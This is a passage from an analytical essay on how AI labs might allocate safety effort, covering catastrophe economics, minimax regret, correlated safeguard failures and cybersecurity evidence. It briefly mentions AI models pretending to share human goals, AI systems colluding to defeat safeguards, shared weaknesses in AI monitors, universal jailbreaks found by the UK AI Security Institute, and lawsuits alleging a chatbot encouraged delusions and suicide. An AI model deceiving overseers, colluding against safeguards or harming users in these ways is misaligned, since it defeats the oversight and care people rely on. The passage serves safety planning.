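Thresholds like these treat each danger separately. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows why the usual test, which is to avert a catastrophe if the benefit exceeds the cost, can then go wrong when a society faces several large dangers. Paying to avert one leaves society poorer, so paying to avert the next hurts more.

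In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a future date. Each would halve consumption, so together they would cut it to a quarter. Suppose society can avert either one by giving up 35% of its consumption, both today and at the later date. With consumption C₀ today and C₁ later, welfare is

−(1/C₀ + 1/C₁)

so a given loss hurts more when people are already poor. Today's consumption starts at 1, which gives these results:

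- Avert neither: −(1 + 4) = −5
- Avert one: −(1 + 2)/0.65 = −4.62
- Avert both: −(1 + 1)/0.65² = −4.73

Society should avert only one of the two catastrophes, although each project passes the usual cost-benefit test on its own. While both catastrophes threaten, society would give up as much as 40% of its consumption to avert one of them, and doing so costs 35%. After averting one, it would give up only 33% of what remains to avert the other, which is less than the cost.

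For a longer list of catastrophes, let τᵢ be the share of consumption that it costs to avert catastrophe i, and wᵢ the largest share that society would give up to avert it alone. With the same welfare formula, Martin and Pindyck convert these into a cost Kᵢ = 1/(1 − τᵢ) − 1 and a benefit Bᵢ = 1/(1 − wᵢ) − 1. Society should then choose the set of catastrophes that gives the highest value of

(1 + the sum of the Bᵢ) / (the product of the (1 + Kᵢ))

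They summarise this as "benefits add, costs multiply". Suppose averting catastrophe 1 costs a third of consumption, and society would give up half to avert it. Averting catastrophe 2 or 3 costs a fifth each, and society would give up three eighths to avert either one. Then K₁ = 0.5 and B₁ = 1, while K₂ = K₃ = 0.25 and B₂ = B₃ = 0.6.

| Catastrophes averted | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.00 |
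| 1 | 2/1.5 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1.6/1.25 | 1.28 |
| 1 and 2 | 2.6/1.875 | 1.39 |
| 2 and 3 | 2.2/1.5625 | 1.41 |
| All three | 3.2/2.344 | 1.37 |

A planner who puts the worst outcome first would start with catastrophe 1, which is also the best single choice. Adding catastrophe 2 raises the score to 1.39, but then adding catastrophe 3 lowers it, so the planner would stop at two. The best plan, however, is to avert catastrophes 2 and 3 but not 1.

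Being more averse to losses doesn't always favour averting the worst catastrophe either. Martin and Pindyck also consider eight catastrophes with random costs and benefits, and vary η, which measures how much more a loss hurts when people are poorer. (In the examples above, η is 2.) When η is 5, society should avert only the "doomsday" catastrophe. When η is 3, it should avert three others instead, but at some lower values it should avert the doomsday catastrophe again. When η is 1, the usual test works for every catastrophe.

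Safety work usually makes a catastrophe less likely without ruling it out. In the model, halving the likelihood of a catastrophe is worth more than half as much as removing it. In the example with three catastrophes, society would give up half its consumption to remove catastrophe 1 and a third to halve that catastrophe's likelihood.

These results matter most when the projects cost a large share of everything a society consumes, and no lab's safety programme comes close to that. The usual cost-benefit test is a good approximation for a few small projects, but it fails when there are many. If averting each small catastrophe is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%, society should avert only 17 of them when η is 2, however many there are. A lab might face a similar problem if several safety projects each needed a large part of its computing power. It would then do better to compare whole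 sets of projects than to approve them one at a time.

The catastrophes in Martin and Pindyck's model make people poorer but don't end society. The result can reverse for disasters that would cause extinction. Suppose there are two such disasters, each with an independent 50% chance of happening. The chance of avoiding both is 25%. Averting one raises it to 50%, and averting the other as well raises it to 100%, so the second success is worth twice as much as the first. If each disaster has only a 1% chance of happening, the gains are nearly equal, at 0.99 and 1 percentage points. So a lab needs to consider this effect only if it thinks the risks of extinction are high.

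### The case for present harms

Some people think that labs should give priority to the harm that AI is already doing. They argue that this harm affects identifiable people, that investigators can count the cases, and that a lab can check whether a safeguard has reduced them. Grey and Segerie report that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, has more than 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. Such harms include car crashes, leaks of personal data and biased hiring. However common these cases become, hardly any single one would come near a threshold of thousands of deaths. A lab could therefore keep every promise in its catastrophe policy while its products continue to injure customers.

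Recent lawsuits against OpenAI are about harm of this kind. Eight US state attorneys general sued on 14 October 2026, following a suit by Florida in June (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

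Someone who puts catastrophes first might call these harms recoverable, because society survives them and the company can correct its product. Society's ability to learn and respond can recover, which is a good reason to treat extinction differently. But a death is irreversible for the person who dies and for their family, and society's recovery doesn't make it less serious.

OpenAI does work on harms that its Preparedness Framework leaves out. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it tested Astra before release on conversations in which signs of self-harm emerge gradually. It also tested how the model treats users under 18 in six areas, including eating disorders and emotional reliance, and Astra did better than the previous model in all six. But OpenAI chose difficult conversations and warns that the scores don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use. So even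 for present harms, which should be easier to measure, an outsider can't tell from these results how many people the new safeguards protect.

### Comparing present harms with catastrophes

Suppose a team could either prevent 20 deaths a year among a chatbot's users or work on preventing a pandemic that would kill a million people. In expected deaths, the two jobs are equally good if the team's work lowers the yearly chance of the pandemic by 0.002 percentage points, for example from 0.1% to 0.098%. To apply the equal-returns rule, the lab has to estimate how much its team can lower that chance, and it can't get that estimate from the fact that the pandemic would kill 50,000 times as many people.

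Counting past deaths doesn't show how likely such a pandemic is either. Even if one had a 25% chance of happening every year, there would be about a 6% chance of seeing none in ten years. A lab that set its budget by recorded harm would spend nothing on preventing the pandemic until it happened. The lab could probably see within a year whether deaths among its users had fallen, but it could not detect a change of 0.002 percentage points in the chance of a pandemic from any record of outcomes. If it funds only work with visible results, it will neglect rare disasters even when working to prevent them would save more lives.

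Lawsuits strengthen this bias because they give a company more financial reason to protect its customers than to prevent a disaster that would mostly harm other people and might cost more than everything the company owns. A policy that forces managers to deal with the worst cases can help correct this. However, if the states' allegations are true, the threat of lawsuits did not protect customers well enough either, so a lab can't safely rely on its lawyers to deal with present harms.

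The choice is usually easier for a deployer. A school that gives its pupils a tutoring chatbot can do almost nothing to prevent an engineered pandemic, but it can make sure a pupil's message about self-harm reaches an adult. The school should therefore direct almost all of its safety effort at present harms, even if its staff believe catastrophes matter more.

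## The view that effort should be spread across different methods

People who favour diversification spread effort over measures that are unlike one another, so that one wrong estimate can't ruin the whole plan. A lab can't check from experience whether a team has lowered the yearly chance of a pandemic by 0.002 percentage points, so it has to rely on estimates that may be badly wrong. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which works through how a developer might argue that its safeguards are good enough, calls its own risk model "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, suggests diversifying the estimates too, by keeping several risk models with different assumptions and comparing their results.

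### When the estimates are wrong

A lab that always funds the projects with the highest estimated value tends to fund those whose value it has overestimated. In the three-threat example, the lab had 30 units of effort. Suppose it doesn't know whether k for threat C is 0.005 or 0.02, so a unit of effort removes either about 0.5% or about 2% of the remaining loss.

| How the lab splits 30 units | Total loss if k is 0.005 | Total loss if k is 0.02 |
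|---|---|---|
| Best split for k = 0.005 | 249.5 | 249.5 |
| Best split for k = 0.02 | 270.1 | 229.5 |
| Equal split | 263.4 | 236.9 |
| Halfway between the two best splits | 257.1 | 234.6 |

If the lab optimises for one value of k and the other is true, it loses about 20 more than necessary. The equal split is never the best, but it loses at most 14 more than necessary. The halfway split loses at most 7.6 more, so a lab can protect itself against a wrong estimate of k without dividing its effort equally.

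### Minimax regret

A plan's regret is the extra loss from choosing it instead of the plan that turns out to be best. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951 that people who can't put probabilities on the possibilities should choose the plan whose largest possible regret is smallest. This rule is called minimax regret.

Manski's *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (2009) uses an imaginary fatal disease to illustrate the case for spreading effort across methods. One of two treatments works, but nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. If a health agency gives everyone the same treatment, either everybody lives or everybody dies. If it gives each treatment to half the people, half are certain to live. Manski thinks one can reasonably argue for either policy.

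Suppose a lab is similarly unsure whether weapons misuse or theft of its model is the larger threat. The table shows how much expected loss, in millions of dollars, the lab would prevent by putting all its effort into one of them.

| | If weapons misuse is larger | If theft is larger |
|---|---|---|
| All effort on weapons misuse | 90 | 10 |
| All effort on theft | 30 | 50 |

If the lab works only on weapons misuse, its regret is zero if that threat is larger and 40 if theft is. If it works only on theft, its regret could be 60. If benefit is proportional to effort and a share w of the effort goes to weapons misuse, the regret is 60(1 − w) when weapons misuse is the larger threat and 40w when theft is. The maximum regret is lowest when these are equal, at w = 60%, where the regret is 24 in both cases.

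Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, gives the general formula. If M₁ is the most by which option 1 could beat option 2, and M₂ is the most by which option 2 could beat option 1, the share for option 1 is

M₁/(M₁ + M₂)

which is 60/(60 + 40) here. A lab that minimised expected loss would not split its effort in this example. It would put everything into weapons misuse if it thought there was more than a 40% chance that this was the larger threat, and everything into theft if it thought the chance was lower. At even odds, working only on weapons misuse prevents an average loss of 50, and the 60% split prevents 46. The lab gives up 4 on average to reduce its largest regret from 40 to 24.

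With minimax regret, the lab doesn't have to estimate how likely each case is, but it does have to decide which cases are possible. If it also considers a case in which work on weapons misuse would prevent a loss of $630 million, while work on theft would still prevent a loss of only $30 million, the share for weapons misuse rises from 60% to 94%. For catastrophes, it may be just as hard to agree on the worst possible case as on its probability.

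Spreading effort also helps a planner learn. If the disease in Manski's example comes in two waves, the agency can see which treatment worked in the first and give it to everyone in the second. In another of his examples, a school district tries a new programme on 32.5% of its students. As results arrive over four years, it raises the share to 40%, 50%, 70% and then 100%. A lab could do this with safeguards against common scams, because the safeguards' effects soon show up in its logs. For rare disasters, it would have to use test results, which may not reflect how well a safeguard works in a real emergency.

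### Equal shares in finance

Investors face a similar problem, and they have far more data. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, tested 14 methods of choosing a portfolio against putting the same amount into every asset. Across seven datasets, none of the 14 was consistently better. Using figures based on the US stock market, they calculated that the standard optimising method would need about 3,000 months of data to beat an equal split across 25 assets, and about 6,000 months for 50 assets. Investors typically use 60 or 120 months. An equal split was still hard to beat when Gelmini and Uberti (2024) repeated the study in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*.

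In an early draft, *1/N* (2006), DeMiguel and colleagues illustrate the problem using two assets that both return 8% a year on average and nearly always move together. The best portfolio holds half of each. But the formula treats estimated returns as exact, so an investor who followed it after mistakenly estimating one return at 9% would put 635% of their money into that asset, funded by betting 535% against the other.

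A lab can't copy this result directly, because it can't spend a negative amount on a threat. When DeMiguel and colleagues ruled out bets against assets, the optimising methods improved but still did not consistently beat equal shares. Competition among investors also tends to remove obvious bargains from the stock market, but nothing similar evens out the returns on safety work. In the three-threat example, the first unit of effort did ten times as much good on A as on C. DeMiguel and colleagues use equal shares only as a benchmark, and they expect optimising to do better when there are few assets, a long record and a large gain to be made. A lab often has only a few threats to compare, which favours optimising, but it has no record for the worst ones.

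The comparison with finance also fails when it comes to shared risk. *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive* (Yuan and Zhou, 2024) shows that equal shares become the best portfolio as the number of assets grows, if a single common factor, such as the whole market, drives their returns and the rest of each asset's risk averages out. An investor with many stocks still bears the risk from the common factor, but earns a return for it. A lab with many safeguards is still exposed to whatever affects all of them, and for the lab this is the shared failure that lets the harm happen.

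### Safeguards that fail together

*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the underground experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, separates the shared cause of failure from the rest. Let s be the chance that one cause defeats two barriers together, and let q₁ and q₂ be the chances that each fails for its own reasons when that cause is absent. The chance that both fail is

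s + (1 − s)q₁q₂

Two independent barriers that each fail 10% of the time will both fail 1% of the time. Now suppose half of each barrier's 10% failure rate comes from a shared cause that makes both fail together, so this cause occurs 5% of the time. Each barrier then has about a 5.3% chance of failing when the shared cause is absent, and the overall chance that both fail is also about 5.3%.

| Barriers | Chance that all fail |
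|---|---|
| Two independent barriers | 1% |
| Two barriers with the shared cause | 5.3% |
| Three barriers with the shared cause | 5.0% |
| Two with the shared cause, plus an independent one that fails half the time | 2.6% |

A third barrier of the same kind barely reduces the risk, while adding a different kind halves it, even if the new barrier is unreliable. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* suggests using barriers that depend on different measurements, technologies or power supplies. A lab might combine a filter on the model's answers with a check on customers' identities, since a cleverly worded request may fool the filter but won't help anyone pass the identity check.

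Even rare shared causes matter when the barriers are otherwise reliable. In *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimate that, for one type of fault in US nuclear plants, about 1% of the failures in a pair of motor-driven pumps disable both. If each pump fails once in 1,000 attempts, both will fail about once in 50,000, instead of once in a million if their failures were independent. The estimates use plant records from 2006 to 2020 and will get harder to update as shared failures become rarer. The plants had 164 shared failures from 1997 to 2001, but only 13 from 2017 to 2020.

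AI labs have no comparable record, but there is evidence that AI models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study of AI-written programs in which a vote among five versions gave less than half the gain in reliability that independent errors would have allowed.

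*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors overlap more between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Mixing models reduces this overlap a little. In a test based on the card game Hanabi, described in *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), different Claude models misread a teammate together 7.5% of the time, compared with 9.0% for copies of one model. Much of the overlap remains because some cases are hard for every model. These tests mostly cover ordinary mistakes, and an attacker who deliberately looks for weaknesses shared by several AI monitors may find more than the tests did.

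### Seven alignment techniques compared

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines whether techniques for making AI systems safe would fail in the same circumstances. Labs often appeal to "defence in depth", which means using several protections so that a system stays safe if any one of them fails.

Dung and Mai considered seven conditions that might make a technique fail:

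- **Cost:** developers are unwilling or unable to pay for it, often because it makes the AI less useful.
- **Capability jumps:** AI becomes extremely capable, or improves very suddenly.
- **Early deception:** models start pretending to share human goals early in training.
- **Collusion:** AI systems cooperate to defeat the safeguard.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other ways.
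- **Hard evaluation:** judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- **Bad generalisation:** a model applies its safety training to new situations in a dangerous way.

For each technique and condition, they argued for a yes, a no or an unclear.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions in which it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the better ones | All except cost and collusion |
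| AI feedback | Another AI rates the answers, using written rules | All except cost |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | All except cost |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | All except early deception; cost is unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and change a model's internal patterns for ideas such as honesty | Early deception, bad generalisation |
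| Scientist AI | A new kind of system explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals | Cost; capability jumps and collusion are unclear |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, then uses the results to train a stronger one | Cost, bad generalisation |

If a lab used human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation together, all three might still fail under any of five conditions. Debate and representation engineering share only one such condition, bad generalisation, so Dung and Mai recommend that labs study how to combine those two. They also suggest public funding for Scientist AI, which private labs may find too expensive, and more research on generalisation, because bad generalisation threatens six of the seven techniques. More generally, they think researchers should often prefer a technique that fails under different conditions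 from the others to a more reliable one that fails under the same conditions.

Dung and Mai's table is a reasonable guide to which combinations deserve study, but a lab can't use it to calculate a risk. A "yes" means only that the chance of failure is not negligible, so a likely failure condition counts the same as an unlikely one. Some of the scores are also doubtful. The table doesn't mark iterated distillation and amplification as vulnerable to deception or collusion, but they write that it may be prone to both. They leave out monitoring and safety testing, which may fail in different circumstances from training methods, so a lab's full set of defences could be more varied than the seven methods in the table. They call the analysis exploratory, and Dung told Foom, a science journalism site, that there had been little systematic thinking about what defence in depth requires.

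### What spreading costs

*Adaptive partial policy innovation* (Manski, 2008) says that minimax regret favours a split whenever the best policy is unclear, except when fixed costs are large. Some safety projects do need a minimum effort before they achieve anything, so a lab that works on everything may not finish any of them.

Spreading a budget can also be worse than concentrating it, even when every project does some good. Suppose a lab can afford either one barrier that fails 2% of the time or two that each fail 10% of the time. If the two fail independently, both will fail together only 1% of the time, so they are safer than the single barrier. But if a shared cause defeats both more than about 1.2% of the time, the single barrier is safer. A lab that doesn't know how often a shared cause would defeat both barriers can't assume that the pair is safer.

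An equal split also depends on how the lab lists its threats. Shah and colleagues describe four kinds: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Split equally, each gets a quarter of the budget. If the lab replaces misuse with separate items for biological weapons, cyberattacks and model theft, the list grows to six. Misalignment's share then falls to a sixth and the total for misuse rises to a half, although nobody has learned anything new about the risks.

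Lists of methods have the same problem. Three filters that read the same text might get three shares of the budget, even though one trick could defeat them all. It would make more sense to group methods that are likely to fail for the same reason and give each group one share, or more if the lab has good evidence that the group is especially effective.

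## How fast returns to safety effort fall

Giving every group of methods a share of the budget makes sense only if a small share achieves something. The right split also depends on how quickly the benefit of further effort shrinks. Suppose the first unit of effort on threat A does ten times as much good as the first unit on threat B. If each further unit on A does 10% less good than the one before, the lab should put about 22 units into A before it starts on B. It should start on B after only three or four units if each further unit on A does half as much good as the last.

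### Two problems that each need ten units

Some work does no good until enough of it is done. Suppose a lab has 10 units of effort and two problems, each with an expected loss of 100. The table shows the total remaining loss under three response curves.

| Response curve | 5 units on each problem | 10 units on one problem |
|---|---|---|
| Each unit removes 10% of the remaining loss | 118 | 135 |
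| Each unit removes 10 points of loss | 100 | 100 |
| Nothing improves before 10 units, which remove the whole loss | 200 | 100 |

On the first curve, the lab should divide its effort between the two problems. On the second, how it divides the effort makes no difference. On the third, dividing the effort wastes all of it, so the lab has to choose one problem, even if the two are equally serious.

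A lab seldom knows in advance the minimum effort a problem needs. Suppose it has 10 units to spend on two problems, each of which needs either 5 units or 10, with equal odds, and it can find out which only by doing the work. An even split solves one problem on average, the same as putting everything into one. But the lab can also put 5 units into the first problem and check whether it is solved. If it is, the lab spends the rest on the second problem, and if not, it continues with the first. This solves 1.25 problems on average. If p is the chance that 5 units are enough, the even split solves 2p problems on average and the step-by-step plan solves 1 + p², which is never less. The plan does require the lab to recognise when it has solved a problem, which is much easier for a broken access control than for a model that may be hiding its goals.

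Other people's reactions can also create a minimum amount of spending needed to have an effect. In Kanai and Matsuura's model of Japan's star ratings, attackers look up companies' public ratings when they choose targets. Extra spending deters them only when it earns the company another star.

### When the last part of the work matters most

Multi-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity such as a code from an app, may be a real example of rising returns. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024) reviews 18 studies of how well security measures work in real organisations. In one, multi-factor authentication cut the risk of an attacker taking over a Microsoft account by 99%. But when the insurance broker Marsh compared eleven measures across whole organisations, multi-factor authentication had the weakest association with fewer insurance claims. The review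 suggests that organisations may have introduced it inconsistently, or that Marsh's clients face more capable attackers.

An example shows how much gaps in coverage could matter. Suppose a company has 1,000 accounts, each with a 1% chance of being taken over in a year, and a second proof of identity lowers that chance to 0.01%.

| Accounts covered | Average takeovers a year | Chance of at least one takeover |
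|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | almost 100% |
| 500 | 5.05 | 99% |
| 900 | 1.09 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 10% |

If a lab has a tool that makes accounts harder to take over, the returns to covering more accounts depend on what a takeover leads to. For 1,000 customer accounts, where each takeover does the same harm, covering each additional 100 prevents the same amount of harm. For 1,000 staff accounts, any one of which would let a thief reach the model's weights, covering the first 900 lowers the risk of theft by about 33 percentage points and covering the last 100 lowers it by 57. The same tool can therefore have constant returns against one harm and rising returns against another. A lab that has measured how well a tool protects one account still has to work out how the harm depends on the number of accounts covered.

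### What surveys of firms have measured

Few researchers have tried to measure how much protection real firms gain from more security effort, and simply comparing firms' security with the harm they suffer gives misleading answers. Firms often buy more security after an attack, and attractive targets buy more to begin with, so the firms with the most security can appear to suffer the most. *SoK*, Woods and Böhme's review of research on cyber risk, shows how simple statistics produce spurious results of this kind.

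Gandal, Moore and colleagues, in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, addressed the problem using data on 993 Israeli firms. In a compulsory government survey in 2020 and 2021, the firms reported which of 20 precautions they used and whether they had dealt with a cyberattack in the past year. On average they used 15, and 46% had dealt with an attack. All of them knew about security directives the government had issued in 2017, but only 384 had fully implemented them. Gandal and colleagues used this difference as an instrumental variable, which means they estimated the effect of precautions from the variation in precautions associated with following the directives. Those that followed the directives had mostly done so before the attacks in the survey.

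| Change in precautions | Change in chance of an incident, simple regression | Change with the instrumental variable |
|---|---|---|
| One more of the 20 precautions | +2.3 points | −4.7 points |
| All six basic precautions | +9.5 points | −37.9 points |

The six basic precautions include strong passwords, prompt updates and encryption. For the riskiest firms, which are large and do business online, adopting all six lowers the estimated chance of an incident from 80% to 42%.

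This is good evidence that precautions help, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The usual 95% range for the six precautions runs from a fall of 81 points to a rise of 5. The method also assumes that following the directives affects incidents only through the precautions in the survey. A vigilant firm might also choose safer suppliers, which would make the precautions look more effective than they are. Gandal and colleagues think their estimates are more likely to be too low, because some firms may have followed the directives only after an attack.

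The study can't show how fast returns fall. Its main model is linear, so the eighteenth precaution is assumed to help as much as the third. The study counts precautions, not their cost, and doesn't separate their individual effects. Its "incidents" include failed attacks that staff had to deal with, and only about a tenth of the firms with incidents reported any harm.

*An Empirical Analysis of the Effectiveness of Information Security Measures* (Iidaka, Hanamura and colleagues, 2013) comes closer to showing the shape of the curve because it examines measures separately. It covers 742 Japanese firms that had encountered a computer virus in the year to March 2012, of which 26% became infected. Only two of nine measures clearly helped: filtering the web pages that staff could open, and restricting which storage devices and computers they could carry in or out. Each lowered the chance of infection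 by about 10 percentage points. Installing security updates at first seemed to raise the risk, but the effect was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the number of employees and computers.

Antivirus software on staff computers helped only in firms that had neither of the two effective measures. This is consistent with falling returns, since the software has less to catch when another measure already blocks the virus's usual route. But only 17 of the 742 firms lacked the software, so the result depends on very few cases.

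Another survey of Japanese firms suggests instead that effort may have to reach a minimum level to be useful. Liu, Tanaka and Matsuura (2008), in *Empirical-Analysis Methodology for Information-Security Investment*, found that technical defences worked notably better when combined with a security policy and staff training. Virus incidents fell significantly in firms that had all three in both 2002 and 2003. The results only weakly supported the investment model the study set out to test. Together, the two Japanese studies suggest that a first measure can make a second worth less if both do the same job, or more if the second helps the first work.

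The 2024 review finds the most consistent evidence for reducing the number of ways into a system and installing updates quickly. In Marsh's data, organisations that hardened their systems were 5.58 times less likely to make an insurance claim, and the figure for the next best measure was 2.92. However, few of the 18 studies could separate cause from correlation, and eleven came from industry, including firms that sell security products. The review also concludes that how an organisation carries out a measure seems to matter more than whether it has the measure in place. This makes a response curve hard to draw, because two firms can buy the same product and end up with very different protection.

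### Do managers spend as the model predicts?

Researchers can also test the Gordon-Loeb model against what organisations spend. Tanaka, Matsuura and Sudoh (2005), in *Vulnerability and information security investment*, studied local governments in Japan, and the data suggested that spending decisions depend on vulnerability. This supports the model as a description of how managers behave, but managers could respond to vulnerability as the model predicts and still be wrong about what their spending achieves.

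The costs of past incidents don't settle that either. RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016) summarises a study by Romanosky of 12,000 incidents at American organisations. A typical incident cost about $200,000, roughly the same as a typical company's annual budget for information security. For that whole budget to stay under the model's 37% ceiling, the company's expected loss without it would have to be more than $540,000 a year, equivalent to about 2.7 typical incidents a year or a small chance of a far more expensive one. Romanosky suggests that companies may already be spending the right amount, given how small these costs are compared with their other losses. But we can't calculate the return on spending from a record of incidents, because we don't know how many more there would have been with a smaller budget.

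Few managers seem to calculate returns. For *Identifying How Firms Manage Cybersecurity Investment*, Moore, Dynes and Chang (2015) interviewed 40 security executives, mostly from large organisations. When asked how they set priorities, the executives most often chose industry best practice and published frameworks, which are structured lists of risks and protections. Only a few used a numerical return on investment. One executive noticed that his team often ignored the ten highest risks in its framework and worked on the eleventh because they thought it was the most important. 46% of the executives thought their own organisation was spending about the right amount, but only 7% thought this of their peers.

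The executives also described a practical reason for returns to fall. Most could get money for their projects, but at several firms senior managers held back funding because they doubted that the security team could hire enough people to do all the work. Once a team has as much money as it can use, another dollar buys very little until the team grows. Moore and colleagues call their findings exploratory, and IBM both sponsored the study and found most of the participants.

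Later work has mostly applied the model without testing it. *Application of the Gordon Loeb model to security investment metrics* (Carfora and Orlando, 2024) uses American data on breaches from 2010 to 2019. The data include the number of records exposed but not the financial loss, so the paper estimates losses with formulas from earlier research. It then takes the response curve from Gordon and Loeb. This is reasonable for a first estimate, but it can't show whether real returns fall as the model assumes.

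### Why lists of safety measures keep growing

Better data would help, but it may not be enough. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that no observation can show that a security measure was unnecessary.

A single breach of a system that has a security measure disproves the claim that the measure is sufficient, but disproving the claim that it is necessary would take a secure system that lacks it. Nobody can show that a system is secure, because one that has never had a breach may have one tomorrow. New evidence can therefore add measures to the list of those considered necessary but can't remove any. Herley used a password of six lower-case letters at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble, and even this doesn't refute the advice to use a longer one.

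A more modest claim is that a measure improves security without being essential. Suppose that people with and without the measure then turn out to suffer equally often. Herley gives three ways to defend the measure anyway:

- It may be a backup. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience until a ship sinks.
- Attackers may have an easier route for now and need this one later.
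- The attack may be too rare for the data to show a difference.

The third defence is often correct. If an attack hits one user in a million each year, by a standard calculation a researcher would need to follow about 47 million users with the measure and as many without it for a year to detect reliably that the measure halves the risk. But if supporters can always use one of these defences, no result counts against the measure.

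Herley thinks this causes waste to accumulate, especially when a measure keeps using resources. Each rule may look reasonable even when the whole list is impossible to follow. For example, someone with 100 accounts who wanted a different strong password for each would have to memorise the equivalent of the first 1,362 digits of pi. Nobody can rank such measures by how much they help, either. In a survey that Herley cites, 231 security experts disagreed widely about which advice to users mattered most.

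The same thing could happen with a continuing cost at an AI lab, such as OpenAI's new monitoring system. If a year goes by without a serious incident, the monitoring may have prevented one, or there may have been nothing to prevent. A manager who proposes removing the system will be blamed if something goes wrong later, and nobody can prove that keeping it was a mistake.

### Replies to the unfalsifiability argument

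*Guarantees in Security* (2024) compares security claims with scientific theories and mathematical theorems, which people improve by revising them when they find counterexamples. This describes well how defences get stronger. But a counterexample in security is usually a successful attack, which gives a lab a reason to add a measure and doesn't help it decide which measure it can drop.

Herley's own remedy is more useful for that. Anyone who recommends a measure should say in advance under what conditions it ought to make a visible difference, so that finding none would count against it. A lab might predict that a new filter will halve the number of successful scams in its logs within three months, and drop the filter if it doesn't.

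Other researchers think that evidence can guide spending even without a decisive test. The 2024 review argues that correlations are a reliable guide when technical understanding supports them. For example, there is a clear reason why closing an unused entrance to a network should help, and the data are consistent with it. *Leveraging Security Data for a Quantitative Evaluation of Security Mitigation Strategies* (Di Tizio, 2023) argues that existing data on attackers and software are enough to measure the effectiveness and cost of many defences. One chapter compares software update schedules by the chance that a state-backed group gets in and the number of updates required.

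A lab needs only a reasonable estimate of what each safeguard contributes, not proof, to move money from one to another. It can get an estimate by switching off a filter in a test and paying people to attack the model. If 300 independent attempts to get help with a weapon all fail without the filter, the lab can be 95% confident that such attempts succeed less than about 1% of the time. Herley would be right that a better attacker might still succeed, so the test doesn't prove the filter unnecessary. But if another project would probably prevent more harm, the lab has a good reason to fund that instead. The estimate depends on the testers' skill, which is a serious weakness for the rarest and most dangerous attackers.

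### Effort needed to defeat AI safeguards

AI developers and governments have begun to measure how much work it takes to defeat a model's safeguards. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute reported how long its experts took to find "universal jailbreaks", techniques that get a model to answer nearly any harmful request of a given kind. They found one for biological misuse in about ten minutes on one model. On another model released six months later, they still succeeded, but it took more than seven hours, roughly forty times as long. The institute also found that safeguards against biological misuse were generally stronger than those against other kinds of harmful request.

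These figures measure the attacker's effort. A response curve also needs the defender's effort, such as how many people and how much computing power the developer used to achieve a fortyfold increase. Without that, nobody can say whether the next hour of protection will take more effort to add than the last.

The benefit also depends on who is attacking. Suppose half of all would-be attackers give up each time the necessary effort doubles. Raising the effort from ten minutes to seven hours would then stop about 98% of them, but it would barely deter a well-funded group willing to spend a month. An attack that takes an expert seven hours may also be beyond a novice's ability, or may take the novice only a minute if the expert publishes the technique.

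Protection can fall even when the defender changes nothing. AISI's hardest simulated network kept out one AI model but not its successor, so a response curve measured with the older model would have been badly out of date within months. Labs therefore need to repeat these measurements whenever attackers get better tools, and record the defender's costs each time.

### Returns to safety research

Returns are harder to measure for research than for a safeguard on a particular system, because a lab can reuse the knowledge that research produces. Research may also require a lot of effort before it produces a large gain. For example, a method for detecting deception may be useless until it works reliably, and then protect every later model. There is no good record of how much risk past safety research has removed per researcher or per dollar.

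The experiment by Chen and colleagues gives a rough idea of how fast returns fall in one kind of research, since the AI agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. If attempts are independent and equally likely to do well, each new attempt is less likely to beat all earlier ones, and the 150th has only a 1 in 150 chance. On average, the first ten attempts would set about 2.9 records, counting the first attempt, and the other 140 would add only about 2.7. Returns would fall more slowly if the agents learned from earlier attempts.

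AI assistance makes each attempt cheaper. At the hourly costs in that experiment, the same money buys 37.5 times as many hours from an agent as from a person. But this helps only with work that agents can do. If people still have to do half the work, such as judging whether a result means anything, doing the other half 37.5 times as fast makes the whole project only about twice as fast.

Making research on a threat more productive can either raise or lower the share of the budget that the threat should get. In the three-threat example, making work on C four times as productive would raise C's share from nothing to more than half of the 30 units. If AI made work on A four times as productive instead, A's share would fall from 18 units to 9.1 and B's would rise from 12 to 20.9, because the lab could deal with most of A with less effort. At present, AI agents help most with faults that a benchmark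 can score. A lab that uses them well may therefore need fewer people on those faults and could move researchers to problems where nobody yet knows how to measure success.

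## How protection against one threat changes the others

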